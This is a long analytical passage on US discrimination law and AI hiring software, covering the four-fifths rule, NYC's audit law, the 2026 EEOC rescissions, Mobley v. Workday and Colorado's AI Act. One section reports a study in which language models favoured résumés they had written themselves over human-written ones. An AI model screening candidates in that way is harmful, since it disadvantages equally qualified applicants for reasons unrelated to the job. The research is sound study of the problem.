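In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the outcome depended on which stage of a promotion process the Supreme Court examined. Connecticut required welfare workers to pass a written exam before considering them for permanent supervisor posts. Of 48 black candidates, 26 passed (54%), compared with 206 of 259 white candidates (80%). The ratio of the two pass rates was 0.68, and the gap between them was nearly four standard errors. Four black employees who had failed the exam sued.

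About a month before the trial, the state promoted 11 of the original 48 black candidates (23%) and 35 of the 259 white candidates (14%), so the final result easily satisfied the four-fifths rule for black candidates. Read literally, the rule would have indicated a disadvantage to white candidates, whose promotion rate was 0.59 times that of black candidates, although the gap was less than two standard errors.

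The state argued that its "bottom line" was fair, but the Court rejected that defence by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that Title VII protects each worker's opportunity to compete, and that promoting other black candidates did nothing for the four who had failed a possibly unjustified exam. The dissenters objected that disparate impact is a theory about groups, so a court should look at how the group fared overall. The Guidelines had told agencies that they usually need not pursue an employer with a fair overall result, but the majority treated this as enforcement policy, not a defence in court.

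Under *Teal*, an employer cannot excuse a discriminatory screen by balancing the numbers at a later stage. This matters for automated hiring because employers often use an algorithm as the first of several screens. Raghavan and Kim point to the opposite danger, in which an early screen passes the test but recruiters later see the algorithm's rankings and favour the group it placed higher.

In *Ernst v. City of Chicago* (2016), by contrast, all the measures agreed. Chicago required paramedic applicants to take a physical skills test. About 800 men and 300 women took it between 2000 and 2009, and 98% of the men passed, compared with 60% of the women. The ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's was 0.61, the gap was about 17 standard errors, and women failed 20 times as often as men.

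The ratio alone did not decide the case, because the city could still defend the test as related to the job. It relied on a validation study, but a federal appeals court found the study unreliable and therefore ruled for the five women who had sued. If the study had been sound, the test might have been lawful despite the same figures.

### From screening step to software metric

Computer scientists who wanted to test algorithms for bias needed a formula, and the four-fifths rule provided one. In 2015 Michael Feldman and colleagues published *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*, which defines a data set as having disparate impact if the minority's rate of favourable outcomes is 80% or less of the majority's. Watkins and Chen compare this definition with the text of the Guidelines and identify several changes in meaning.

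Under the Guidelines, agencies will "generally" regard a low ratio as evidence of disparate impact. Under the 2015 definition, a low ratio is itself disparate impact, so an employer's justification no longer affects the result. The rule also expanded from employment decisions to any yes-or-no decision, and from race, sex and ethnicity to any characteristic that divides people into two groups.

The comparison group also changed. The Guidelines compare each group with the group that has the highest selection rate, but the metric compares the minority with the majority. Suppose an employer selects 60% of a small group and 45% of the majority. Under the Guidelines, the majority's ratio is 45/60, or 0.75, and the employer fails. Under the metric, the ratio is 60/45, or 1.33, and the employer passes. Watkins and Chen suggest a better formula, which divides every group's rate by the highest rate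 and reports the lowest result. They would still not call it "disparate impact", because that term refers to a body of law with several further steps.

They then looked at seven software packages that developers use to measure bias. As of February 2022, the makers of six suggested an 80% threshold. The hiring-software company pymetrics described four-fifths in its documentation for Audit-AI as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". The makers of Aequitas, another package, extended the threshold to other measures, such as the false positive rate. Two companies offered the metric for use in finance, although the federal fair-lending rules did not mention four-fifths.

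Microsoft's Fairlearn was the exception and had no recommended threshold. Watkins and Chen found a data scientist who, seeing no threshold in Fairlearn, applied the 80% figure from IBM's package. The four open-source packages had more than 600,000 downloads in total, though one user's systems can download the same package many times.

Several of the packages also include a "disparate impact remover", which alters the data until the ratio is acceptable. A court or regulator would first want to know why the disparity arose, because the remedy depends on the cause. Watkins and Chen fear that companies will present a passing ratio as proof of compliance and skip the more expensive work of finding the cause. They have no data on how often this happens, and they concede that the 2015 paper used the 0.8 figure only for convenience and may not have caused its spread. They show that a mistaken account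 of the law was widely available to developers, but not how many people it misled.

### When the check becomes a target

Courts apply the ratio to what happened to real applicants. Raghavan and Kim examine what changes when developers apply it before release. Developers ordinarily train a model to predict as accurately as possible. Some researchers have built methods that instead find the most accurate model with an impact ratio of at least 0.8. In practice, vendors of hiring software more often test a finished model, remove the data that contribute most to a disparity, rebuild the model, and repeat until it passes.

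For decades, industrial psychologists have calculated the ratio of selection rates between groups before using a test, but they weighed the result against the test's validity and other considerations. An automated constraint replaces that judgement, so the developer may never learn which other models were possible, or notice if the chosen one depends heavily on where candidates went to university.

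The developer also chooses the test data. Suppose a model selects 50 of 100 men in a data set and 30 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.6. If the developer adds 50 highly qualified women and the model selects them all, the women's rate rises to 80 of 150, or 53%, and the model passes, though it will treat the next woman who applies as it would have before. A company worried about significance tests can use a small data set, in which few gaps are statistically significant.

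Most models produce a score and the employer chooses the cut-off, so an employer can also pass the test by setting a low one. If 90% of men and 80% of women score above it, the ratio is 0.89, which is above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. But if recruiters call people in order of score, and men hold most of the top places, the ratio at the cut-off has little to do with who gets an interview.

An honest developer faces some of the same problems. A model that passes the four-fifths test with applicants in New York may fail it in Atlanta or Phoenix, or in New York a few years later. Raghavan and Kim warn that there may be no useful model that passes in two different places, which is a problem for a vendor selling one product nationwide. For some tools, it is also unclear who counts as an applicant. If a recruiter asks a job site for its ten best matches, the applicant pool could be everyone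 on the site, everyone in the industry or everyone with the right qualifications, and the choice may determine whether the tool passes.

### What a good ratio can hide

A model that selects people at random is useless, but it will pass the four-fifths rule, apart from chance variation, because random selection favours no group. The ratio depends only on whom the model selects and which group each applicant belongs to, so it doesn't measure validity, meaning whether the people selected are better at the job.

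The four-fifths rule can also hide unequal errors, because it compares only selection rates. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, of whom 50 could do the job well, and a model selects 40 from each group. The impact ratio is 1. But if the model's predictions are less accurate for the second group, it might select 36 good candidates from the first group and only 20 from the second. It would then have rejected 14 good candidates from the first group and 30 from the second. The employer may also see the second group's hires perform worse and conclude that the group is less able.

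An investigator usually cannot detect this after the fact, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed, but a developer often can, because the training data include past employees' results. Raghavan and Kim therefore want pre-release audits to report a model's accuracy, both overall and for each group, and whether people from different groups with the same score perform equally well. They add that passing an audit should never protect a company from a later lawsuit, because that protection would give the company more reason to rig the data.

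People who never applied are also missing from the figures. An employer that advertises only where few women will see the job may attract a few very strong female applicants and report a high ratio. A large recruiting drive, meanwhile, can lower the ratio of an employer that is trying to widen its intake.

The four-fifths rule is also unreliable for small groups. If three Native Americans apply, their selection rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and one decision can determine whether the model appears to treat them fairly or exclude them. Leaving such groups out of the test avoids false alarms, but then nobody checks how the model treats them. The test also never covers groups that share no protected characteristic, such as the people in the lending example who type in lower case.

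Finally, some newer systems describe candidates instead of accepting or rejecting them. They may extract skills from a CV or write a paragraph about a candidate for a manager to read. A biased summary could keep someone from getting the job, but there is no selection rate to calculate.

### New York City's audit law

New York City has gone furthest in writing the impact ratio into AI law. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, prohibits employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The law does not require ratios for age or disability, and auditors may leave out any category that makes up less than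 2% of the data.

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The auditor therefore doesn't have to guess which cut-off an employer will choose, but the figure may mislead if the employer interviews only the top 5%.

The city set no minimum ratio, so under its rules an employer may publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although the published figure would be useful evidence for anyone planning a discrimination suit. Employers must measure and disclose the ratio whether or not the tool is unlawful, and other laws determine whether they may keep using it.

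Few employers appear to have disclosed anything. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement and largely leaves employers to decide whether theirs do. Outsiders cannot tell an employer that has decided its tool is exempt from one that has no tool or one that ignores the law. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools in use may generally have had ratios that high, or employers with lower ratios may have found reasons not to publish. Either way, employers may have treated 0.8 as a pass mark even though the law sets none.

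The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints, and fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation. This approach suits the law poorly, because rejected candidates who don't know that an algorithm scored their application have little reason to complain. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller showed that the department had received only two complaints in the two years from July 2023. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

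### The case for a simple number

Raghavan and Kim criticize the ratio, but they would still keep parity tests, the broader class of measures that compare selection rates, as one part of an audit. Their best argument is that these tests can reveal bias in an employer's records. If an employer undervalued women for years, its performance reviews will rate them too low, and a model that reproduces those reviews will look accurate. Measures of validity and error rates will miss the problem because they are calculated as if the reviews were correct. A comparison of selection rates does not use the reviews, so it will still show the disparity.

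A simple check can also lead companies to build better models. Developers can often produce several models that are about equally accurate but differ widely in how they affect different groups. A company that expects someone to calculate its ratio has a reason to look for the model with the smallest disparity between groups.

Significance tests cannot simply replace the ratio, either. In the last row of the table, an employer with a million applicants in each group selects 50% of one and 49.8% of the other. The gap is statistically significant but too small to justify an investigation by itself. In 1978 few employers had enough applicants for this to happen. A hiring platform that screens millions of people will fail a significance test over trivial differences, so its regulator will need some measure of how large the differences are.

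A regulator that considered the ratio, the standard errors and the number of additional rejections together would avoid the worst mistakes in the table with little more work. Most of the damage comes from the consequence that drafters attach to the 0.8 threshold. The threshold is a crude but serviceable reason to ask an employer for an explanation, but if meeting it ends the inquiry, companies have an incentive to adjust their ratios.

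### The 2026 rescissions

The federal government is now withdrawing from this kind of measurement. In July 2026 the EEOC listed rescinding the Uniform Guidelines among ten planned actions. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes the list as a statement of intent with no legal effect of its own. The law firm Seyfarth reported that the commission planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines and their appendix, and had explained very little of its reasoning. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, has since cited the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion when discussing the Guidelines.

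By late October the commission had sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The Office of Personnel Management, which took over from the Civil Service Commission, has already removed references to the Guidelines from federal hiring rules, effective 31 July. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* notes that federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures.

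The EEOC has moved faster on its workforce data. Since 1966 it had required companies with at least 100 employees, and federal contractors with at least 50, to file an annual form called the EEO-1. The form gives the number of workers of each sex, race and ethnicity in ten broad job categories (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). It does not cover applicants, so nobody could use it to calculate an impact ratio. But it could point investigators to problems such as a company having hardly any black managers, and the EEOC used it to set priorities and in some investigations.

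On 21 July 2026 the commission voted 2-1 to propose ending the requirement. The proposal also covered five related reports, EEO-2 to EEO-6 (EEOC, 2026). The commission argued that the data were unnecessary for enforcement and that the burden of collecting them outweighed the benefit. Lucas said the reports might encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, voted against the proposal and said it would cripple the agency's ability to protect workers. Former Democratic commissioners and civil rights groups also objected that the agency would lose a critical tool for finding patterns of discrimination.

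The commission voted 2-1 to end the collection after a hearing and a month of public comment, Hsu (2026) reported on 8 December in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*. Congress could still overturn a final rule, but only with the president's signature (HSF Kramer, *EEOC Proposes to Eliminate EEO-1 Reporting*, 2026). Some state and local reporting requirements may continue.

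Rescinding the Guidelines would not stop courts from using significance tests. It also would not change Local Law 144, because New York's rules contain their own formula. The 80% thresholds in bias-testing software would stay until someone edited them. Developers could then end up training models to satisfy a federal rule of thumb that no federal agency still uses, while employers lost the official text that explains when to disregard it.

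## AI hiring tools: the harms discrimination law reaches and those it does not

As federal agencies stop measuring and pursuing disparate impact, courts will largely decide how discrimination law applies to hiring software through private lawsuits. The most closely watched is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

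### Treating the vendor as the employer's agent

Mobley sued Workday, not the employers, so the court first had to decide whether discrimination law covers a software vendor. Title VII and the federal statutes on age and disability discrimination apply to employers and employment agencies. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because it did not support any theory under which Workday would count as either, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

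His second attempt did better. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Lin again rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, since agencies find candidates for employers and Mobley had found the jobs himself. But the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a company becomes an agent when an employer gives it a function employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or a program then does the work.

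At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday's lawyer to suppose that a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically black college, and that the employers who buy it don't know this. The lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against the employers would fail unless they knew. If the law did not cover the vendor either, nobody would be liable for deliberate race discrimination. Lin called this "the very gap that the agency theory is intended to address".

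Her ruling does not make every software company an agent. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and deletes everyone over 40, only the employer is liable, because the spreadsheet's maker has no part in that choice. Workday allegedly takes part in choosing applicants, because its tools recommend some and reject others.

Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley had argued that Workday knew its tools had unequal effects, but under the appeals court precedents that bind Lin, knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it. Workday has since told HR Dive (2026) that it does not train its AI recruiting tools to use, or even identify, characteristics such as race, age or disability. If true, that would help rebut a claim of intentional discrimination, but the surviving federal claims all allege disparate impact. The race claim would be at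 risk if courts adopted the Office of Legal Counsel's reading of Title VII, while the age claim relies on a statute that the office's opinion does not address.

### The age-discrimination collective

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other older applicants into a collective action, a group suit that includes only people who opt in. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday from September 2020 onwards and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The employer must also have received that result, unless Workday rejected the applicant automatically. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in that period and that hundreds of millions of people might join. Lin answered that if discrimination had been widespread, that was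 no reason not to tell people about the lawsuit.

She recognised a broader injury than losing a job. Applicants who want a court order against the practice need only show that they had to compete on "unequal footing" and that they intend to apply again. Even an unqualified applicant could meet that test, though probably not the one for damages. Discrimination law can therefore cover a small loss in someone's chances, repeated over hundreds of applications, as long as the loss is linked to a protected characteristic.

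### The 2026 rulings

Lin ruled in March 2026 that job applicants, not only existing employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination statute. Two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have held that they cannot, so an older applicant who sued in Chicago or Atlanta would lose a claim that can go ahead in San Francisco. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July Lin refused to let Workday appeal the question before the case ends.

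On 22 June Lin let claims under California's employment discrimination law proceed, including those of applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that this law makes a vendor directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not the employer is also liable. If the ruling stands, applicants could still sue Workday under California law even if Congress or the Supreme Court narrowed the federal claim. Lin dismissed one plaintiff's new claim of bias against Asian Americans on the procedural ground that the plaintiff had not asked permission to add it.

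On 1 June, the court held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data. Privilege encourages companies to test candidly, since they don't have to fear handing the results to an opponent. It also means the applicants have to build their own statistics from incomplete records.

On 10 November Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Workday argues there is no evidence its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of those 15,000, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Employers choose which features to switch on, and two companies built the three features in dispute. In their declarations, applicants described the same rejections or silence from 112 employers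 that had enabled one of those features and from nearly 500 that had not.

That last comparison is a fair criticism of the declarations. Most applicants fail to get most jobs, so a long run of rejections cannot show what caused them. But the comparison is not evidence that the tools treat older people equally. Testing that would require comparing scores by age, and Workday says the data its opponents obtained contain no ages. No court has yet found that Workday's software disadvantages anyone. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued.

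### Résumés that the model wrote itself

Hiring software that treats every race, sex and age group alike could still reject people for bad reasons. One of these reasons has emerged only since applicants and employers both began using language models.

For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés written by people before language models were common and had several models write versions for the same people. Each model then chose between a human's version and its own. The models strongly preferred their own writing, even after the researchers controlled for quality. On the paper's measure, the bias against human-written résumés ranged from 68% to 88% across the main commercial and open models. The models also tended to prefer their own résumés to those of other models.

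The researchers next simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Candidates who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own. The gap was widest in business fields such as sales and accounting. If 10% of the candidates who wrote their own résumés were shortlisted, 12% to 16% of those who used the employer's model would be. The impact ratio would range from 0.81 down to 0.63, and a ratio of 0.63 would be enough to draw an investigator's attention if people who write their own résumés were a protected group.

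People who write their own résumés are not a protected group, so a model's preference for its own writing usually breaks no discrimination law. An older applicant might have a claim if older people used these models less and so lost disproportionately more jobs, but a 25-year-old who wrote her own résumé would not. The size of the effect in real hiring is uncertain, because the study was a simulation and developers have since replaced many of the models in it. Simple measures that made it harder for a model to recognise its own writing cut the bias by more than half. However, an employer would first have to look for the problem, and an audit that compares only races and sexes would not detect it.

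### The same people rejected everywhere

If ten employers use the same model to assess a candidate, they all repeat any mistake it makes, whereas ten managers reading the résumé themselves may disagree.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) calls this pattern "outcome homogenization" and proposes measuring it by comparing how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen if the systems made their mistakes independently. If ten employers each wrongly reject half of all qualified applicants, and their errors are independent, about one qualified applicant in 1,000 is rejected by all ten. If the employers share one model, 500 in 1,000 are. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so an audit of any single employer would show no difference.

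In their experiments, training systems on the same data reliably increased this clustering of failures. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for racial or other groups, so comparing group averages can miss much of it. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Connor Toups and colleagues found the same pattern in commercial systems for recognising text, images and speech. Every product they studied failed on some of the same inputs, and later improvements to individual products rarely helped with those.

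Neither study looked at hiring. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and included a résumé-screening task. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company tended to share errors, but the larger and more accurate models made highly similar errors even when different companies had built them. Employers who buy from rival vendors may therefore still reject the same people, and the problem may grow as models improve.

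This evidence establishes a mechanism, but nobody has yet measured how many workers it shuts out of a real labour market. Workday's defence suggests a reason for caution, since the same software may work quite differently from one employer to the next if each chooses its own features and settings.

### Groups that nobody has named

Like the lower-case typists in the lending example, applicants screened by real hiring software can be scored differently because of how their text is formatted. Alene Rhea and colleagues (2022), in *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction in Hiring*, audited two products that infer an applicant's personality from documents or online profiles. One of them, Crystal, often gave the same résumé different personality scores when it was submitted as a PDF and as plain text.

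Elisa Harlan and Oliver Schnuck (2021), journalists at the Bavarian public broadcaster, tested a video-interview product for *Objective or Biased*. Glasses, a headscarf or a bookshelf in the background changed the product's personality scores. A Muslim woman whose headscarf lowered her score might have a claim of religious discrimination, but an applicant whose score was lowered by the blank wall behind him would not.

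A job applicant whom hiring software marks down for having no bookshelf behind him could move his chair in front of one, but he doesn't know that the software scores this, so a trivial trait is as hard for him to escape as an inborn one. Wachter calls this "artificial immutability". People grouped by such a trait also struggle to find one another and complain, because the group has no ordinary social meaning.

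Her argument is strongest when the criterion stays fixed long enough to harm the same people repeatedly. If the software penalises blank walls one month and lamps the next, each penalised applicant has had bad luck, which is less like belonging to an excluded class.

### Creel and Hellman on arbitrary rejection

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman (2022) begin by asking what people mean when they call an algorithm's decision arbitrary. The complaint may be that the decision is unpredictable, unconstrained by any rule, or made for no good reason. An algorithm normally follows a rule, so the last complaint matters most here. For example, a model may rely on a fluke in its training data.

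They then argue that an arbitrary rejection by one private employer usually does not wrong the applicant. A government owes its citizens reasons, but a private firm has no general duty to choose its staff rationally. If a bakery hires only people whose surnames have an even number of letters, it harms itself, and the applicants it rejects can apply to another bakery. US law is largely consistent with this view.

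When many employers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms trained on the same data, a person may lose access to a whole field of work for no reason that anyone could give her. Creel and Hellman argue that this is wrong because it excludes her from a broad range of opportunities. A valid requirement, such as a medical degree for surgeons, can exclude people just as widely, but those people can at least learn why it exists and sometimes meet it. Creel and Hellman propose adding some randomness so that systems do not all make the same mistake about the same person.

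The first half of the argument is open to challenge. An employer that advertises for the best-qualified candidate and asks for three hours of tests invites people to rely on its promise of a sensible assessment. Candidates it rejects over a bookshelf have some ground for complaint, even if there are many other employers. Their complaint is about a broken promise, though, which is closer to consumer protection than to equality. Under Creel and Hellman's own reasoning, it also seems better to measure the share of a person's realistic options that a rule closes than to count employers. In a town with one hospital, a nurse can lose every local job to a single arbitrary rule.

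An economist might object to the second half on the grounds that shared software does not reduce the number of jobs, so every opening the excluded person loses goes to somebody else. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg's *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024) uses a mathematical model to compare employers who share one algorithm with employers who judge applicants independently. In the model, sharing tends to select weaker candidates, but it matches more applicants to their first choice, because applicants the algorithm ranks highly can choose among all the employers. It also reduces the advantage of people who can send out more applications. Since each person can take only one job, employers who only rank applicants will eventually reach those lower on the list.

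This weakens the argument but does not refute it. Where jobs are plentiful, a shared ranking may only send people to employers they like less. Where jobs are scarce, or the software discards everyone below a fixed score, the same low-scoring people get nothing every time. Losing five offers out of five harms a person much more than losing one, so concentrating the losses on the same people does more harm even if the total number of lost offers stays the same. So Creel and Hellman are right that scale can create a wrong that no single employer commits, but whether it does depends on how employers use the tool and on the labour market.

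A legislature that accepted this would find it hard to write a duty for employers, because no employer can see what the others decided. The vendor is the more natural choice. Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, and its servers hold their applicants' data. Its customer contracts currently bar it from looking at that data, except under a court order.

### What other laws cover

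One could reply that discrimination law was never meant to address every harm in hiring. Other laws also apply, and each covers some of the harms that discrimination law leaves out.

**Consumer reporting law** addresses secrecy and factual mistakes. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 covers companies that regularly assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports to others, including employers. An employer must tell applicants and get their permission before obtaining such a report. It must also give applicants a copy before rejecting them because of the report, and they can dispute errors.

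In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026, two job applicants argue that these duties apply to AI scores. Eightfold's platform rates applicants from zero to five on their likelihood of success, and Fortune (2026) names Microsoft and PayPal among its users. According to the National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026), the applicants allege that Eightfold gathered data on more than a billion workers and that employers discarded low scorers before any human saw their applications. Because the applicants do not claim that the scores are biased, they do not have to show a protected characteristic or present statistics about groups. If they win, the blank-wall applicant would have the same rights as anyone else.

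Eightfold disputes the claims and asked the court in April to dismiss the case, arguing that the FCRA does not cover software that analyses what applicants themselves provide for an employer's internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that courts should not stretch old statutes to fill gaps that legislatures could fill with new ones. Both arguments are persuasive if Eightfold only compares a résumé with a job description, but much less so if it adds information from elsewhere, as the applicants allege, because the act was written to cover the compiling of outside information about people. The CFPB supported a broad reading of the act in a 2024 circular but withdrew the circular in May 2025.

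Even a complete victory would do little to change the quality of the decision. An applicant can dispute false information, such as a statement that she never finished her degree, but not the weight a model gives to accurate information.

**Privacy law** gives people some control over automated decisions. Under rules that California's privacy regulator completed in 2025, businesses that let software replace human judgement in hiring must tell applicants beforehand and explain on request how it reached its result. They must comply from January 2027. Applicants can also opt out in some cases, but an employer need not offer this if it uses the tool only to assess ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and does not "unlawfully discriminate". The exception therefore depends partly on discrimination law, though the requirement that the tool work might help someone rejected over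 a file format.

Disability law goes further than the law on race or sex in protecting individual applicants. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids selection criteria that tend to screen out a person with a disability, unless the criteria are job-related and necessary. The person doesn't have to prove a disparity between groups. Jill Hughes, one of Mobley's co-plaintiffs, argues that hiring tools can treat medical leave or interruptions in employment as signs of poor health. Lin dismissed her claim in March for lack of detail and allowed a more detailed version in June. Bussing, an employment lawyer who analysed the March ruling in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, expects many more claims that AI has inferred something an applicant never disclosed. An employer that rejects applicants with gaps in employment may therefore break the law by excluding a cancer survivor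 but not by excluding someone who spent the same year travelling.

**State rules** mostly strengthen enforcement of existing protections. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of 14 states declared in September 2026 that disparate-impact claims remain valid under state and federal law. It also reports that New York City began proactive investigations under its audit law in January and has issued its first real fines. Since October, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The applicant must still have a discrimination claim, so the change does not help someone who loses a job because she wrote her own résumé.

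## Colorado's AI Act and its definition of algorithmic discrimination

Connecticut's rule helps only people who already have a discrimination claim, whereas Colorado tried to make companies look for discrimination before anyone sued. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was the first broad state restriction on private companies' use of AI, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*. A federal court paused enforcement two months before the act was due to take effect, and in May 2026 the legislature replaced it with a law that does not define algorithmic discrimination.

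### The definition, clause by clause

The 2024 act defined "algorithmic discrimination" as any condition in which the use of an AI system "results in an unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people on certain grounds.

The definition refers to the "use" of an AI system, so a biased model that nobody has deployed does not meet it. "Results in" means that the system must have put someone at a disadvantage. "Treatment or impact" covers both disparate treatment and disparate impact. But "unlawful" most naturally applies to both, so a disparity that the employer or lender could justify under discrimination law would not count. The act did not specify which law the treatment or impact had to violate.

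The protected grounds included age, race, sex, religion and disability. They also included reproductive health, veteran status and limited proficiency in English, which Title VII does not list. A ground could be "actual or perceived", so the act could protect an applicant whom a model wrongly classified as disabled.

It is less clear whether the longer list protected anyone new. Suppose a warehouse's hiring model marks down people with limited English for a job that requires almost no English. Limited English proficiency is a listed ground, but the definition covers only unlawful treatment. Unless another law forbids marking these applicants down, perhaps as discrimination by national origin, the definition arguably does not apply. JD Supra's *OFCCP Week in Review* (2024), a bulletin that called the act a "nightmare", said the act went beyond existing civil rights law. That was true of the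 duties the act created, but if the claim means that the act prohibited new kinds of outcome, it is harder to reconcile with the word "unlawful".

The act also excluded three kinds of conduct from the definition. A company could use a high-risk system solely to test itself for discrimination, for example by running old loan applications through a model it suspected of bias. It could also use one solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The third exclusion covered private clubs. None of these exclusions affected claims under other laws, so an employer that rejected men to hire more women could still face a Title VII suit.

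### From "increases the risk" to "results in"

The bill introduced in the Colorado General Assembly was broader, covering any AI system that "materially increases the risk" of unlawful treatment or impact. The Senate kept those words in its 2 May 2024 text but replaced them with "results in" in its 3 May text. The House kept the new wording in its 8 May text.

Suppose a hospital starts using a vendor's tool to rank applicants for nursing jobs. The vendor then runs a new test and finds that the tool ranks nurses over 50 far below equally qualified younger ones, for no reason connected with the work. No nurse over 50 has applied yet. The tool meets the earlier definition because using it greatly increases the risk of unlawful age discrimination, but it doesn't meet the enacted one because no applicant has been disadvantaged.

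The difference matters most for reporting. A developer had to notify the attorney general and its known customers within 90 days of discovering that a deployed system had caused algorithmic discrimination, or was reasonably likely to have done so. The vendor's test result would have started that period under the earlier definition, but under the enacted one it would have started only once the vendor discovered that the tool had probably disadvantaged an older nurse.

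The vendor would still have had to deal with the fault, because both versions required reasonable care against "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" of algorithmic discrimination. Under the earlier definition, this meant guarding against the risk of an increased risk, so the senators may have changed it simply to tidy the text. But the change also meant that the attorney general would no longer be warned while the problem was easiest to fix.

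### What companies had to do

Most of the act's duties applied to "high-risk" systems, whether or not anyone had broken the law. A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a decision that significantly affected a person's access to education, employment, credit, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or the cost or terms of any of these. The definition of algorithmic discrimination determined which faults a company had to look for.

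Developers had to give their customers documentation on a system's training data, its limitations and how they had tested it for discrimination. Companies that used such a system, called deployers in the act, had to run a risk-management programme and complete an impact assessment at least once a year, and again within 90 days of substantially modifying the system. The assessment had to analyse whether the system posed a foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination and describe what the company had done about it. A deployer that discovered such discrimination had 90 days to tell the attorney general. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could avoid some of these duties, but not the duty of reasonable care.

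The act gave people affected by a decision some rights that did not depend on discrimination. If a hiring version of the model rejected people who typed their names in lower case, the employer would have had to tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the decision, let her correct any wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The act would not have required the employer to look for the flaw or protect later applicants from it, because discrimination law does not forbid rejecting people for how they type their names.

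### Foreseeing what a court would say

Suppose the same employer uses the model that rejects people who have moved home often, most of whom belong to one racial group. Its engineers can measure the racial gap in an afternoon. To complete the impact assessment, the company must also judge whether the gap poses a foreseeable risk of *unlawful* impact. That depends on whether the model could pass the rest of the disparate-impact test, which a court might not decide for years, and on whether the relevant law is federal or Colorado's own. By June 2026 the Justice Department had adopted a much narrower reading of the federal law than courts had applied for decades.

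The duty to notify the attorney general was even more awkward, because a deployer that reported algorithmic discrimination would be stating in writing that its system had produced an unlawful result. The act exempted impact assessments from public-records requests when the attorney general asked for them, but it did not exempt the notice. A cautious lawyer would probably have advised the deployer to record an unexplained disparity, which it did not have to report, without calling it discrimination.

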